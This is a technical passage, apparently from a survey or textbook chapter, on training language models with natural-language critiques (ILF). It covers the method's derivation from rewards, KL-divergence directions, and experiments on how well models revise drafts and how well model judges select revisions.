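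The test set is too small to rank the better methods. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a 36% pass rate can be as high as 4.8 points, so the 3-point lead over human repairs could easily be due to chance. The 14-point lead over reference programs is much less likely to be due to chance.

GPT-3 and CodeGen are also long obsolete. CodeGen failed beginners' programming exercises on most first attempts, so it could gain a lot from a few dozen corrected programs. Current models rarely make such mistakes, and these experiments don't show how much they would learn from critiques of the mistakes they do make.

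### Why revisions can teach as well as better texts

Training on revisions worked about as well as training on human summaries, and much better than training on the MBPP reference programs. This is puzzling because the revisions were not the best texts available in either experiment. Evaluators preferred the chosen revisions to the drafts 69.1% of the time, but preferred the human summaries to the drafts 83.2% of the time. In the MBPP experiment, the reference programs and the revisions were all correct.

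The researchers attribute this to revisions being closer to what the model would write anyway. This could help because tokens the model already considers likely produce smaller derivatives in the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives a target token the probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the token's raw score (the number the model turns into a probability) is $p - 1$, which has size $1 - p$. The size is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01.

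In the summing example, the revision `sum(lst[::2])` repeats most of the model's own draft. Training on these familiar tokens changes the model little, and most of the training signal comes from the slice, where the mistake was. A reference program might be just as correct but use a loop, a counter and unfamiliar variable names. Training on it would also push the model towards many choices unrelated to the mistake.

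Measurements on the training texts fit this account. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3 had an average loss of 1.19 on the drafts, 1.37 on the revisions and 1.61 on the human summaries, so the human summaries were the least predictable for it. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the ILF model also predicted new revisions better than the model trained on human summaries predicted new human summaries. This result is weaker evidence, because texts from one model may be more uniform than texts from 31 people.

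For code, Chen and colleagues compared the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of reference programs, human repairs and revisions. The distributions looked similar, but the reference programs included more extreme cases, with a perplexity of 100 or higher. They speculated that this was why the model learned so little from the reference programs.

The human repairs and the reference programs were both correct and both written by people, but fine-tuning on the repairs gave a pass@1 of 33%, compared with 22% for the reference programs. So the benefit does not depend on a model having written the text. Unlike the reference programs, the repairs started from CodeGen's own drafts. They therefore resemble the model's own output and also correct its particular mistakes, and the experiment cannot separate these two advantages.

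Later studies without critiques found a similar pattern. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) reports that two newer models predicted answers written by language models better than human answers to the same questions, and that they learned more from the answers of stronger models than from human ones. On MBPP, one of the tests in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), a Mistral model scored 32.5% after training on reference programs and 36.2% after training on programs by GPT-4.

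In the same study, however, Mistral's score fell to 30.6% when a model rewrote the reference programs in its own words. On grade-school maths problems, rewritten solutions raised the score from 44.2% to 50.2%, but GPT-4's own solutions raised it to 62.0%. If familiar wording were the main advantage, rewriting should have helped more. GPT-4's solutions may also have been better explained or have taken steps that were easier to learn.

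The model's own drafts were the most predictable texts, but training on them gave worse summaries than training on revisions. A useful target has to be easy for the model to learn and better than what it already writes. Revisions offer a compromise because they improve on the drafts and are still more predictable than human summaries.

The hardest finding to fit into this account concerns how far training moved the model. Chen and colleagues reasoned that familiar targets should require smaller changes to the model's weights. Scheurer and colleagues expected the same for summaries, and measured the KL divergence between GPT-3 before and after fine-tuning. They found the opposite:

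| Fine-tuning data | Loss before training | KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) | KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Revisions (ILF) | 1.37 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Human summaries | 1.61 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

ILF moved the model furthest in both directions of the measure, and the human summaries, which were the least familiar to it, moved it least. Closeness may have helped by making the targets easier to learn, so that the model got further towards them in the same amount of training, but it can't have helped by keeping the change small. Human summaries vary from writer to writer, so their effects on the model may partly cancel out, while revisions from a single model would move it more consistently in one direction. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the larger shift may account for some of ILF's advantage.

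To measure the change, the researchers sampled text from the models without giving them a Reddit post to summarise. The figures therefore describe how much the models' writing changed in general, and the models could rank differently by how much their summaries changed.

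## Why imitating the best revisions approximates learning from a reward

The fine-tuning step of ILF uses no reward. It trains the policy to reproduce the chosen revision token by token, as if a human had written it. But Scheurer et al. and Chen et al. derive this step from a reward through a chain of approximations, and the derivation also shows what the critique is for.

### From a reward to a fine-tuning loss

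Suppose that $R(x, y)$ measures how good an output $y$ is for a prompt $x$. The derivation first turns this score into a target distribution in which better outputs are more likely:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(x, y))}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp(\beta R(x, y')).$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta$ sets how much quality counts. At $\beta = 0$ every possible text is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the best texts take up more and more of the probability. (In the RLHF objective, $\beta$ stood for the strength of the KL penalty, which works in the opposite direction. Here $\lambda$ will stand for that strength.)

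The policy should come as close as possible to the target, so training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p^*(y \mid x) \log p^*(y \mid x) - \sum_y p^*(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Training cannot change the first sum, because the policy does not appear in it. That leaves

$$L = -\sum_y p^*(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

which is the cross-entropy loss of supervised fine-tuning, with every possible output as a target and $p^*$ as its weight. Anyone who could draw texts from $p^*$ would only need to fine-tune on them.

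Unfortunately, drawing from $p^*$ directly is impractical. Computing $Z(x)$ means scoring every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{225}$ texts of 48 tokens, the length limit for the summaries. *Importance sampling* avoids this by drawing texts from an easier distribution $q$ and correcting for the difference with weights:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[w(y) \log \pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

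This is exact as long as $q$ can produce every text that $p^*$ can. In practice, $q$ also has to produce good texts reasonably often, or nearly all the samples will have negligible weights. ILF therefore uses the whole procedure of drafting, criticising and revising as its $q$:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_{d,\, c} \pi(d \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, d)\; \rho(y \mid x, d, c).$$

Here $d$ is the draft, $c$ is the critique, $p(c \mid x, d)$ is the probability that an annotator writes that critique, and $\rho$ is the refiner. In this derivation, the critique makes good outputs easier to find without changing what the policy should learn. In the code experiment, for example, none of CodeGen's own attempts at the training tasks passed the tests, but some of the refiner's revisions did.

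The weights still contain two unknown quantities. The first, $Z(x)$, cancels if each weight is divided by the sum of the weights for the $N$ sampled revisions, a step called self-normalisation. The second, $q(y \mid x)$, is a sum over all possible drafts and critiques. The researchers assume that it is about the same for every sampled revision, so that it cancels too:

$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\beta R_j)}.$$

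The final step is to let $\beta$ grow without limit. The revision with the highest score then gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. The loss becomes $-\log \pi(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)$, which ILF minimizes in its fine-tuning step.

### Three revisions and their weights

Suppose the refiner writes three revisions of one draft, with selection scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The table shows each revision's weight with and without the assumption that $q$ is constant.

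| | Revision A | Revision B | Revision C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Probability under $q$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weight at $\beta = 1$, assuming constant $q$ | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Weight at $\beta = 1$, using the real $q$ | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Weight at $\beta = 10$, assuming constant $q$ | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Weight at $\beta = 10$, using the real $q$ | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

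At $\beta = 1$, the real $q$ gives the largest weight to C, the worst revision, because the weights apply to each copy of a revision and C is rare. If the refiner wrote 1,000 revisions, about 600 would be copies of A and only 100 would be copies of C, so each copy of C has to count for more.

Without that correction, how often the refiner produces each output also affects what the policy learns. Suppose A, B and C were the only possible outputs. At $\beta = 10$ the target gives them probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A policy trained on many revisions with the constant-$q$ weights would instead learn 0.93, 0.06 and 0.003, because A has the highest score and also appears most often among the revisions. In general, such a policy learns a distribution proportional to $q(y \mid x) \exp(\beta R(x, y))$, in which the unwanted factor $q$ gives extra weight to revisions the refiner produces often.

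### How well the approximations hold

Scheurer and colleagues justify treating $q$ as constant by arguing that human feedback is high quality, so the samples are all equally good. This is an odd reason, because $q$ measures how likely a revision is, and equally good revisions can differ greatly in likelihood.

However, the assumption does little harm once $\beta$ is large, because differences in score then outweigh any fixed difference in $q$. At $\beta = 50$, revision A gets more than 99.9% of the weight with or without the assumption. The remaining problem is that the refiner has to write the best revision before it can be selected. If A's probability were 0.1 instead of 0.6, five attempts would all fail to produce it 59% of the time.

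A more serious approximation is to treat the selection score as the reward. The derivation assumes that $R$ measures quality, but for summaries the score is a model's judgment of whether the revision followed the critique. This is a reasonable substitute if the critique covers what matters, and annotators reported that 92% of their critiques addressed every important shortcoming. But a revision can follow the critique and still introduce a new mistake, and the model can misjudge whether the revision followed the critique.

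Scheurer and colleagues tested selection by asking people to compare each chosen revision with a random one:

| Selection method | Wins against a random revision |
|---|---|
| Similarity between embeddings of the revision and the critique | 48.3% |
| Prompted model, five wordings tested separately | 50.0% to 58.0% |
| Prompted model, average of the five wordings | 56.0% |
| Reward models trained on 5,000 preference labels | 61.8% and 63.3% |
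| Longest revision | 65.0% |

The standard errors are about 3 points, so the prompted model's 56.0% is only about two standard errors above chance. A perfect judge's choice would win about 90% of the time if the random revision came from the same five and there were no ties. ILF's method is much closer to chance than to perfect selection.

Even this weak selection seems to have helped. Selected revisions beat the drafts 69.1% of the time, compared with 63.9% for randomly chosen ones. Still, an infinite $\beta$ is a strange choice when the score is so noisy. If the scorer wrongly ranks A above a better B, B still gets a third of the weight at $\beta = 1$ in the table, but it gets none as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Unit tests provide a much better score, although a wrong program can pass three tests by luck.

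ILF also keeps only one target for each prompt. In the code experiment, about 730 of the refiner's 3,840 revisions passed, but Chen and colleagues kept only 78, one picked at random for each solved task. This keeps easy tasks from dominating the training data, but it also discards most of the alternative solutions the refiner found.

For summaries, another problem is that normalising the weights within each prompt makes them depend only on the differences between scores. Revisions scored 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 get the same weights as revisions scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so a prompt with five poor revisions contributes a training target that counts as much as any other. The code version avoids this because a task with no passing revision contributes nothing.

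### The critique as a better prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make a similar argument about RLHF, whose objective $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward minus the penalty $\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. They define a target of their own,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\big(r(x, y) / \lambda\big),$$

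where $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this target into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z(x) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as bringing the policy closer to $\pi^*$.

The target has the form of Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. For example, if $r$ is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and $\lambda = 1$, the posterior is the original model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. This interpretation also explains why the penalty is necessary. Without it, the best possible policy produces only the highest-scoring text, even when the reward is perfect, which Korbak and colleagues call *distribution collapse*.

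ILF fits the same pattern as RLHF, but with the distribution of revisions as its prior. A policy trained with the constant-$q$ weights learns a posterior proportional to $q(y \mid x) \exp(\beta R(x, y))$, where $q$ is that prior. Because the refiner uses critiques to produce the revisions, much of the improvement happens before they are scored, whereas in RLHF the prior doesn't use critiques and all of the improvement has to come from the reward.

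In an appendix, Scheurer and colleagues derive the same distribution a second way. They treat "this output is good" as an event and try to maximise its probability with *expectation–maximisation*, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first improves the proposal $q$, which ILF does with critiques, revisions and selection. The second fits the policy to samples from $q$ by ordinary fine-tuning. This derivation describes the procedure better than the importance-sampling one because it does not require $q$ to be constant.

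Standard expectation–maximisation is guaranteed never to lower its objective if its first step chooses the best possible $q$, which is the policy's own distribution reweighted by quality. ILF uses the refiner's distribution instead. Scheurer and colleagues argue informally that the refiner's samples should be better than the drafts because they use the information in the critique. This is plausible, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

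### The direction of the divergence and the variety of outputs

RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, while ILF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \pi)$. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the two can favour different policies. Suppose the target gives two good summaries a probability of 49.95% each and gives nonsense the remaining 0.1%. Neither of the following policies matches it:

| | Narrow policy | Broad policy |
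|---|---|---|
| First good summary | 98% | 40% |
| Second good summary | 1.9% | 40% |
| Nonsense | 0.1% | 20% |
| KL(target ‖ policy), the direction in ILF | 1.30 | 0.22 |
| KL(policy ‖ target), the direction in RLHF | 0.60 | 0.88 |

ILF uses *forward* KL, which favours the broad policy because it heavily penalises a policy that almost never writes something likely under the target. The narrow policy scores better under the *reverse* KL used in RLHF, which penalises writing things that are unlikely under the target.

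Chen and colleagues argue on similar grounds that ILF trains a model to produce a diverse set of good outputs, whereas reinforcement learning looks for the single best policy. Some later experiments support this. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) added a term to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each output against the average of its group. The term pulls the policy's probabilities within each group towards $\exp(r/\alpha)$ weights, which are ILF's weights with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, this raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a forward-KL term led to several styles of solution and a reverse-KL term to only one. However, the KL term in those experiments kept the model close to its starting point, and ILF uses KL differently.

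The direction of the KL divergence matters much less when the target distribution is concentrated. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual contrast between the two directions is too simple. It shows that both directions tend to specify concentrated targets when regularisation is weak and all correct answers receive equal rewards.

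ILF has this problem in an extreme form. Forward KL makes a policy cover whatever the target contains, but as $\beta$ goes to infinity, the target shrinks to the outputs with the highest score. A policy that produces only those outputs is also optimal for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the case that Korbak and colleagues warn about. The argument for diversity therefore applies to a moderate $\beta$, which the experiments did not use.

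ILF's training data keep some variety because the refiner writes only a few revisions per prompt. Picking the best of $N$ samples produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, assuming no ties. With ILF's five revisions per summary, the divergence is 0.81, compared with 3.17 for the best of 64. For code, every passing program has the same score of 1, so even an infinite $\beta$ does not favour one over another. A policy trained this way can learn any kind of correct program that the refiner tends to write.

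### Older methods and a policy-gradient view

Weighted imitation is much older than language models. *Reward-weighted regression* samples actions from the current policy $\pi_k$ and fits the next policy to them, with more weight on those that earned more:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\big[\exp(\beta R(x, y)) \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) traces the algorithm to Peters and Schaal (2007), who built on an idea from Dayan and Hinton (1997). ILF is close to this method with the refiner in place of $\pi_k$.

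*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) improved reward-weighted regression considerably by subtracting the average return for the situation from each reward before taking the exponential. The same change would not affect ILF, because its weights already depend only on differences between scores for the same prompt.

With rewards of 0 and 1, weighted imitation becomes *rejection sampling*, in which a model is fine-tuned only on its successful outputs. The code version of ILF is rejection sampling with critiques to raise the success rate. Its relation to maximising the reward follows from the inequality $z \geq 1 + \log z$. For rewards that are never negative,

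$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\Big[R\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\Big[R\,\Big(1 + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

Training can change only one part of the last expression, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[R \log \pi(y \mid x)]$, which is the objective of fine-tuning on successful samples. Such fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which credits this view to Qin and Springenberg, notes that the bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from the model that supplied the data. In ILF, the policy differs greatly from the refiner that supplies the data from the start, because only the refiner has read the critique. If the policy is 100 times less likely than the refiner to write a given passing program, the ratio of their probabilities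 is 0.01, but the bound replaces it with −3.6.

Song and colleagues make the link to reinforcement learning explicit. They let one model play both roles and write $x'$ for the prompt together with the draft and the critique. Their general objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x')}\, A(x, y)\right],$$

where $A$ is the reward or an estimate based on it. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the distribution that wrote the revisions, $\pi(\cdot \mid x')$, and $A$ is the reward. The revision probabilities cancel, leaving the expected reward of the model's first attempt, so this version optimises exactly what users care about. Now suppose instead that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the first-attempt policy, $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$, and $A$ is 1 for a correct revision and 0 for any other. The gradient becomes

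$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\big[R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

which is the gradient for fine-tuning on the correct revisions. Refine-then-imitate training is thus a special case of a policy-gradient objective.

In this form, a failed revision has a reward of 0, so it has no effect on the policy, even though it may show which mistake the model keeps making. In experiments on logic puzzles and mathematics, rejection sampling did worse than a version that subtracts a baseline from the reward, so that failed outputs become less likely. But *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that ignoring failures puts an upper limit on the objective and keeps training stable, whereas training on them can ruin a model.

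The same experiments offer some support for ILF's least convincing assumption, that the probability of a revision is constant. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and gave better results without importance weights, even though the weights are correct in theory. A text's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences multiply. If each token of a 200-token revision is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is about 0.00004, and if each is 5% more likely, it is about 17,000. A few revisions with huge weights can then dominate an update. Song and colleagues' weights correct towards the first-attempt policy and ILF's towards $p^*$, but both divide by the probability of the revision. Treating that probability as constant introduces a bias, which may well do less damage than the noise from using its real value.

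## Whether models revise their drafts as the critique asks

Critiques can improve the training data only if the refiner uses them. Suppose a refiner is given a comment that `sum(lst)` adds up every element, and its revision passes the tests. The comment may not have caused the improvement, because the refiner might have corrected the mistake without it or produced a passing revision by chance. A revision can also improve without fixing the flaw that the critic named, as when a summary becomes fuller and clearer but keeps its factual error.

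Researchers therefore have to measure whether the revision is better overall, whether it fixes the named flaw, and whether it would have fixed that flaw without the critique. To find out whether the critique caused the fix, they need a control, and they have used three kinds:

- **No critique.** The refiner gets the draft and a request to improve it. This shows how much a second attempt achieves alone.
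- **A shuffled critique.** The refiner gets a comment that someone wrote about a different draft. If revisions get worse, the content of the right comment mattered. However, an unrelated comment can also mislead the refiner, so this comparison may exaggerate the benefit.
- **A bare "wrong".** The refiner learns that the draft has a fault, but not what it is. This isolates what the rest of the critique adds, as in the Critique-GRPO experiment, where full evaluations corrected far more answers than a bare verdict.

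### Early tests with GPT-3 and CodeGen

Scheurer and colleagues first tested models on a task that a computer could score. They gave each model a sentence containing up to ten offensive words, with an instruction to remove up to three particular ones, and counted how often the output exactly matched the correct sentence. The largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) succeeded 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2%, and the two smaller ones less than 2%. The largest instruction-tuned model scored 35.8%, so tuning didn't help. An exact match is a strict standard, but in 2023 only the largest of these models could follow even a simple correction with any frequency.

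For summaries, human evaluators compared each revision with its draft and checked whether it fixed the most important flaw in the critique.

| | Preferred to the draft | Fixes the main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revision with a critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Revision with a critique, best of five by selection score | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Compared with asking the model to revise without a critique, providing one raised the share of revisions that fixed the flaw it named by about 19 points, but the share of preferred revisions by only 4.5. Most of the overall improvement came from asking the model to try again. Even with the critique, half of the revisions didn't fix the flaw. Summaries that people wrote from scratch avoided it 74.0% of the time. The same annotator wrote both the critique and the summary for each post and probably had the flaw in mind,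 so these summaries aren't a clean control without critiques.

Chen and colleagues tested CodeGen with both matching and shuffled critiques of its code. Its pass@10 on programs it had previously failed to write was 13.8% with the matching critique and one worked example in its prompt, and 4.0% when the critique was of another program. So the model was using the critiques, although it rarely succeeded even with the right one. The experiment had no condition without a critique, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from misleading critiques.

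Repairs succeeded less often when the critique named more bugs. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the refiner one correction at a time. That may help, but programs with more bugs are harder to repair whatever the critique says. The researchers also noticed that an early GPT-3.5 model often wrote correct revisions after writing a wrong or irrelevant critique, so a passing revision is poor evidence that the refiner followed the critique.

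### Ten rounds with a critic who knows the answer

By 2025, models could follow far more complicated instructions. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how fully they used good critiques. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a critic model (GPT-4.1 mini) receives the correct answer, all the earlier attempts and, for five of the nine tests, a full worked solution. The critic explains which step went wrong without revealing the answer, and a filter masks the answer if the critic does reveal it. The solver then tries again with all its earlier attempts and critiques in view, for up to ten rounds.

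The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. Jiang and colleagues compared each solver's accuracy with a target, the accuracy it would reach if it successfully used all the feedback. Faulty critiques lower the target, so a solver doesn't lose credit for failing to follow bad advice.

Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. The size of the shortfall varied a great deal:

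- On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 points below the target. The test has only 30 questions, so this is about five to eight questions.
- On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the shortfall was 3 to 8 points.
- On ordinary five-digit multiplication, both versions of Claude were nearly perfect by the end, while the Llama models did worse.
- On multiplication in base 16, no solver exceeded 20%, although the masking removed only the final sum and left the partial products visible.

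More informative critiques helped on every test. On AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. When told only that its answer was wrong, Maverick still missed about 14% of GPQA questions after all its attempts. The questions have only four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right by the fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that solvers often kept returning to the same one or two choices.

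Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the failed exchanges with Claude by why the question stayed unsolved. Depending on the test, it classified 63% to 100% of the failures as the solver failing to use a clear and accurate critique. Human annotators checked a sample and agreed with 96% of the classifications.

The researchers call these failures "resistance", which may be misleading. A solver that can identify exactly which step is wrong may still be unable to do the mathematics. In one published example, Llama 4 Scout twice answers that wheat began the Green Revolution, despite a critique pointing it to an earlier crop. There is a strong case that wheat is the right answer, so the critique itself is questionable. Whether the refiner ignores a critique or can't carry it out, however, there is no good revision to imitate in training.

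Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the shortfall. They found no consistent link between the shortfall and the topic's familiarity, measured by views of its Wikipedia page. The models did not improve less on harder problems either, since they gained more over the rounds on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication. The three Llama models also did not fail the same set of questions. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of them failed, all three failed only 7%.

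They also reported no significant correlation between a solver's confidence in its first answer and its final accuracy on multiplication. They measured confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens, which partly reflects how predictable the wording is. This measure is too crude to rule out that models resist correction when they are sure of an answer.

Making the solver's outputs more random in each round barely helped. It worked better to generate 25 answers, discard any that had already failed and pick one of the rest, but accuracy still fell short of the target. Part of the improvement comes from the discarding step, which applies the "wrong" verdicts for the solver.

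### Critiques compared with second chances

*Feedback Friction* tested solvers that are well behind today's models and compared them with an ideal. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open-weight models and compared them with what they could do through repeated attempts alone. Thirteen models, from 1 to 120 billion parameters, each served as both solver and critic. The critics normally did not see the correct answer. In the control condition, solvers saw their previous attempt but no critique.

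The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose between the first attempt and the tenth, averaged over solvers.

| Test | No critique | Solver's own critique | Best critic for each solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

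Repeated attempts produced roughly half the gain that solvers made with their best critic. Some of the gain from repeated attempts is built into the measure, because the exchange ends once an answer is correct, so later attempts can only raise the score. The last column also somewhat overstates the gain with a critic, since Cupiał and colleagues picked the best critic for each solver after seeing the results. Still, a difference of 10 to 17 points seems too large to attribute to that choice alone.

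A solver's own critiques helped most on programming and grid puzzles. There the critic also saw details of the failure, such as the first test a program failed, so its critiques could pass on information that the solver lacked. On language puzzles, where the critic had no such information, critiques added only 1.5 points.

Gains depended much more on the choice of solver than on the choice of critic. Differences between solvers explained 77% to 97% of the variation, and differences between critics explained only 1% to 12%. The same thirteen models filled both roles, so a wider range of ability among the solvers can't account for this.

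The best solver on the first attempt was also not always the best at using critiques. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tests, but Gemma usually gained more from critiques and finished ahead. A model's ordinary benchmark scores may therefore not predict how well it revises, which is a reason to test its revisions before choosing it as a refiner.

### Planted mistakes and real complaints

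A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, but it cannot check much of what people ask for. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dealt with this by damaging good answers in known ways. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash write four flawed drafts of each, 2,000 in total. In each draft, it swapped a cause with its effect, left out an essential detail, replaced one name or number with another, or reversed a piece of logic. For example, it could remove the condition from a database command so that the command deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones.

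Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual critique of each mistake, including how to fix it. Two models then revised the drafts with and without these critiques, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision fixed the planted mistake.

| Refiner | Drafts | Fixed without a critique | Fixed with a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | Planted mistakes | 86.3% | 95.6% |
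| Qwen3-8B (small) | Planted mistakes | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | Real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | Real conversations | 26% | 53% |

For the small model's planted mistakes, the paper's detailed results give 49.2% and 80.8% instead of 42.7% and 77.9%. In both pairs of figures, the critique adds more than 30 points. The large model gained much less because it could already find most of the mistakes. Only about a tenth of its successful fixes depended on the critique, so its raw success rate of 95.6% would greatly exaggerate how much the critique helped.

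Less informative comments helped less. When the critique identified the problem without giving the solution, the large model's success rate rose by about 6 points and the small model's by 17. A critique that said only "wrong" added about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one. These effects are smaller than those in the Critique-GRPO experiment, perhaps because a planted mistake is a small change to an otherwise good answer, and a capable model may find it when it rechecks the answer.

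The last two rows of the table use 1,000 complaints that people made spontaneously while talking to chatbots. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove complaints that only reflected personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. The gains of 19 and 27 points are limited evidence that ordinary users' comments are useful, because the measurement is much weaker here than for the planted mistakes. The judge's agreement with humans, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.81 for the planted mistakes and only 0.24 for the real complaints. The judge also checked whether a revision addressed the complaint, which gives an advantage to the refiner that had read it, even if the complaint was mistaken.

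### Judges that choose the uncorrected revision

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, more generally, which of two revisions was the better response. This time they gave it the conversation and both revisions, but not the critique. For the large model's revisions of planted mistakes, Gemini chose the one written without a critique 37.8% of the time and the one written with a critique 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties.

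This could be reasonable when both revisions fixed the mistake, since the one written without a critique might have improved other things. The researchers therefore looked at just the pairs in which only the revision written with a critique fixed the mistake. The judge should have chosen that revision every time.

| Refiner | Drafts | Pairs | Judge chose the corrected revision |
|---|---|---|---|
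| Large | Planted mistakes | 205 | 54.6% |
| Small | Planted mistakes | 574 | 80.8% |
| Large | Real conversations | 215 | 34.0% |
| Small | Real conversations | 274 | 54.0% |

With the large model and real conversations, the judge chose the uncorrected revision almost twice as often as the corrected one. That figure is uncertain because the judge agreed only weakly with human annotators, but the results for planted mistakes are more reliable and point to the same problem.

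The likely explanation is that a model has trouble judging a flaw that it couldn't have found. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same mistake without the critique, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the critique. Style also seems to affect the judgments. Revisions written without a critique made proportionally more changes to tone and formatting, and a judge that misses the substantive error may prefer the more polished text.

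This is a serious problem whenever a model selects the revisions to train on. A critique is most valuable when it identifies something the model would have missed, and a general judgement of quality is least reliable in those cases. Researchers can therefore pay people to write critiques and then discard the revisions that benefited most from them. The same bias can make a successful method look useless if researchers evaluate it with a model's preferences.

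The obvious remedy is to show the critique to the model that selects the revisions. ILF does this for summaries by asking the model whether a revision incorporated the feedback. A judge that could see how to fix the flaw agreed closely with people about whether revisions had fixed planted mistakes, but not about whether they had resolved real complaints. Showing the selector the critique may therefore not be enough when the critique is vague or the right correction is unclear. Unit tests avoid this problem for code, as long as they cover the flaw the critic found.

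### Training models to use critiques

If the refiner is the weak point, it can be trained. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, a copy of CodeGen, on 44 human repairs. Its pass@10 rose from 13.8% to 47%, although the two figures come from somewhat different sets of tasks. With so few examples, the model probably learned more about applying comments to programs than about programming.

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, used reinforcement learning instead. Their method turns ordinary problems with known answers into conversations in which a solver attempts a problem and a critic comments on each wrong answer. The critic can be the same model as the solver and still give useful comments, because it also sees the reference solution or test results. The solver earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer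 within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise, so it learns to use the comments to improve its next attempt. The researchers checked whether critics gave away the solution and found that they did so in less than 1% of cases.

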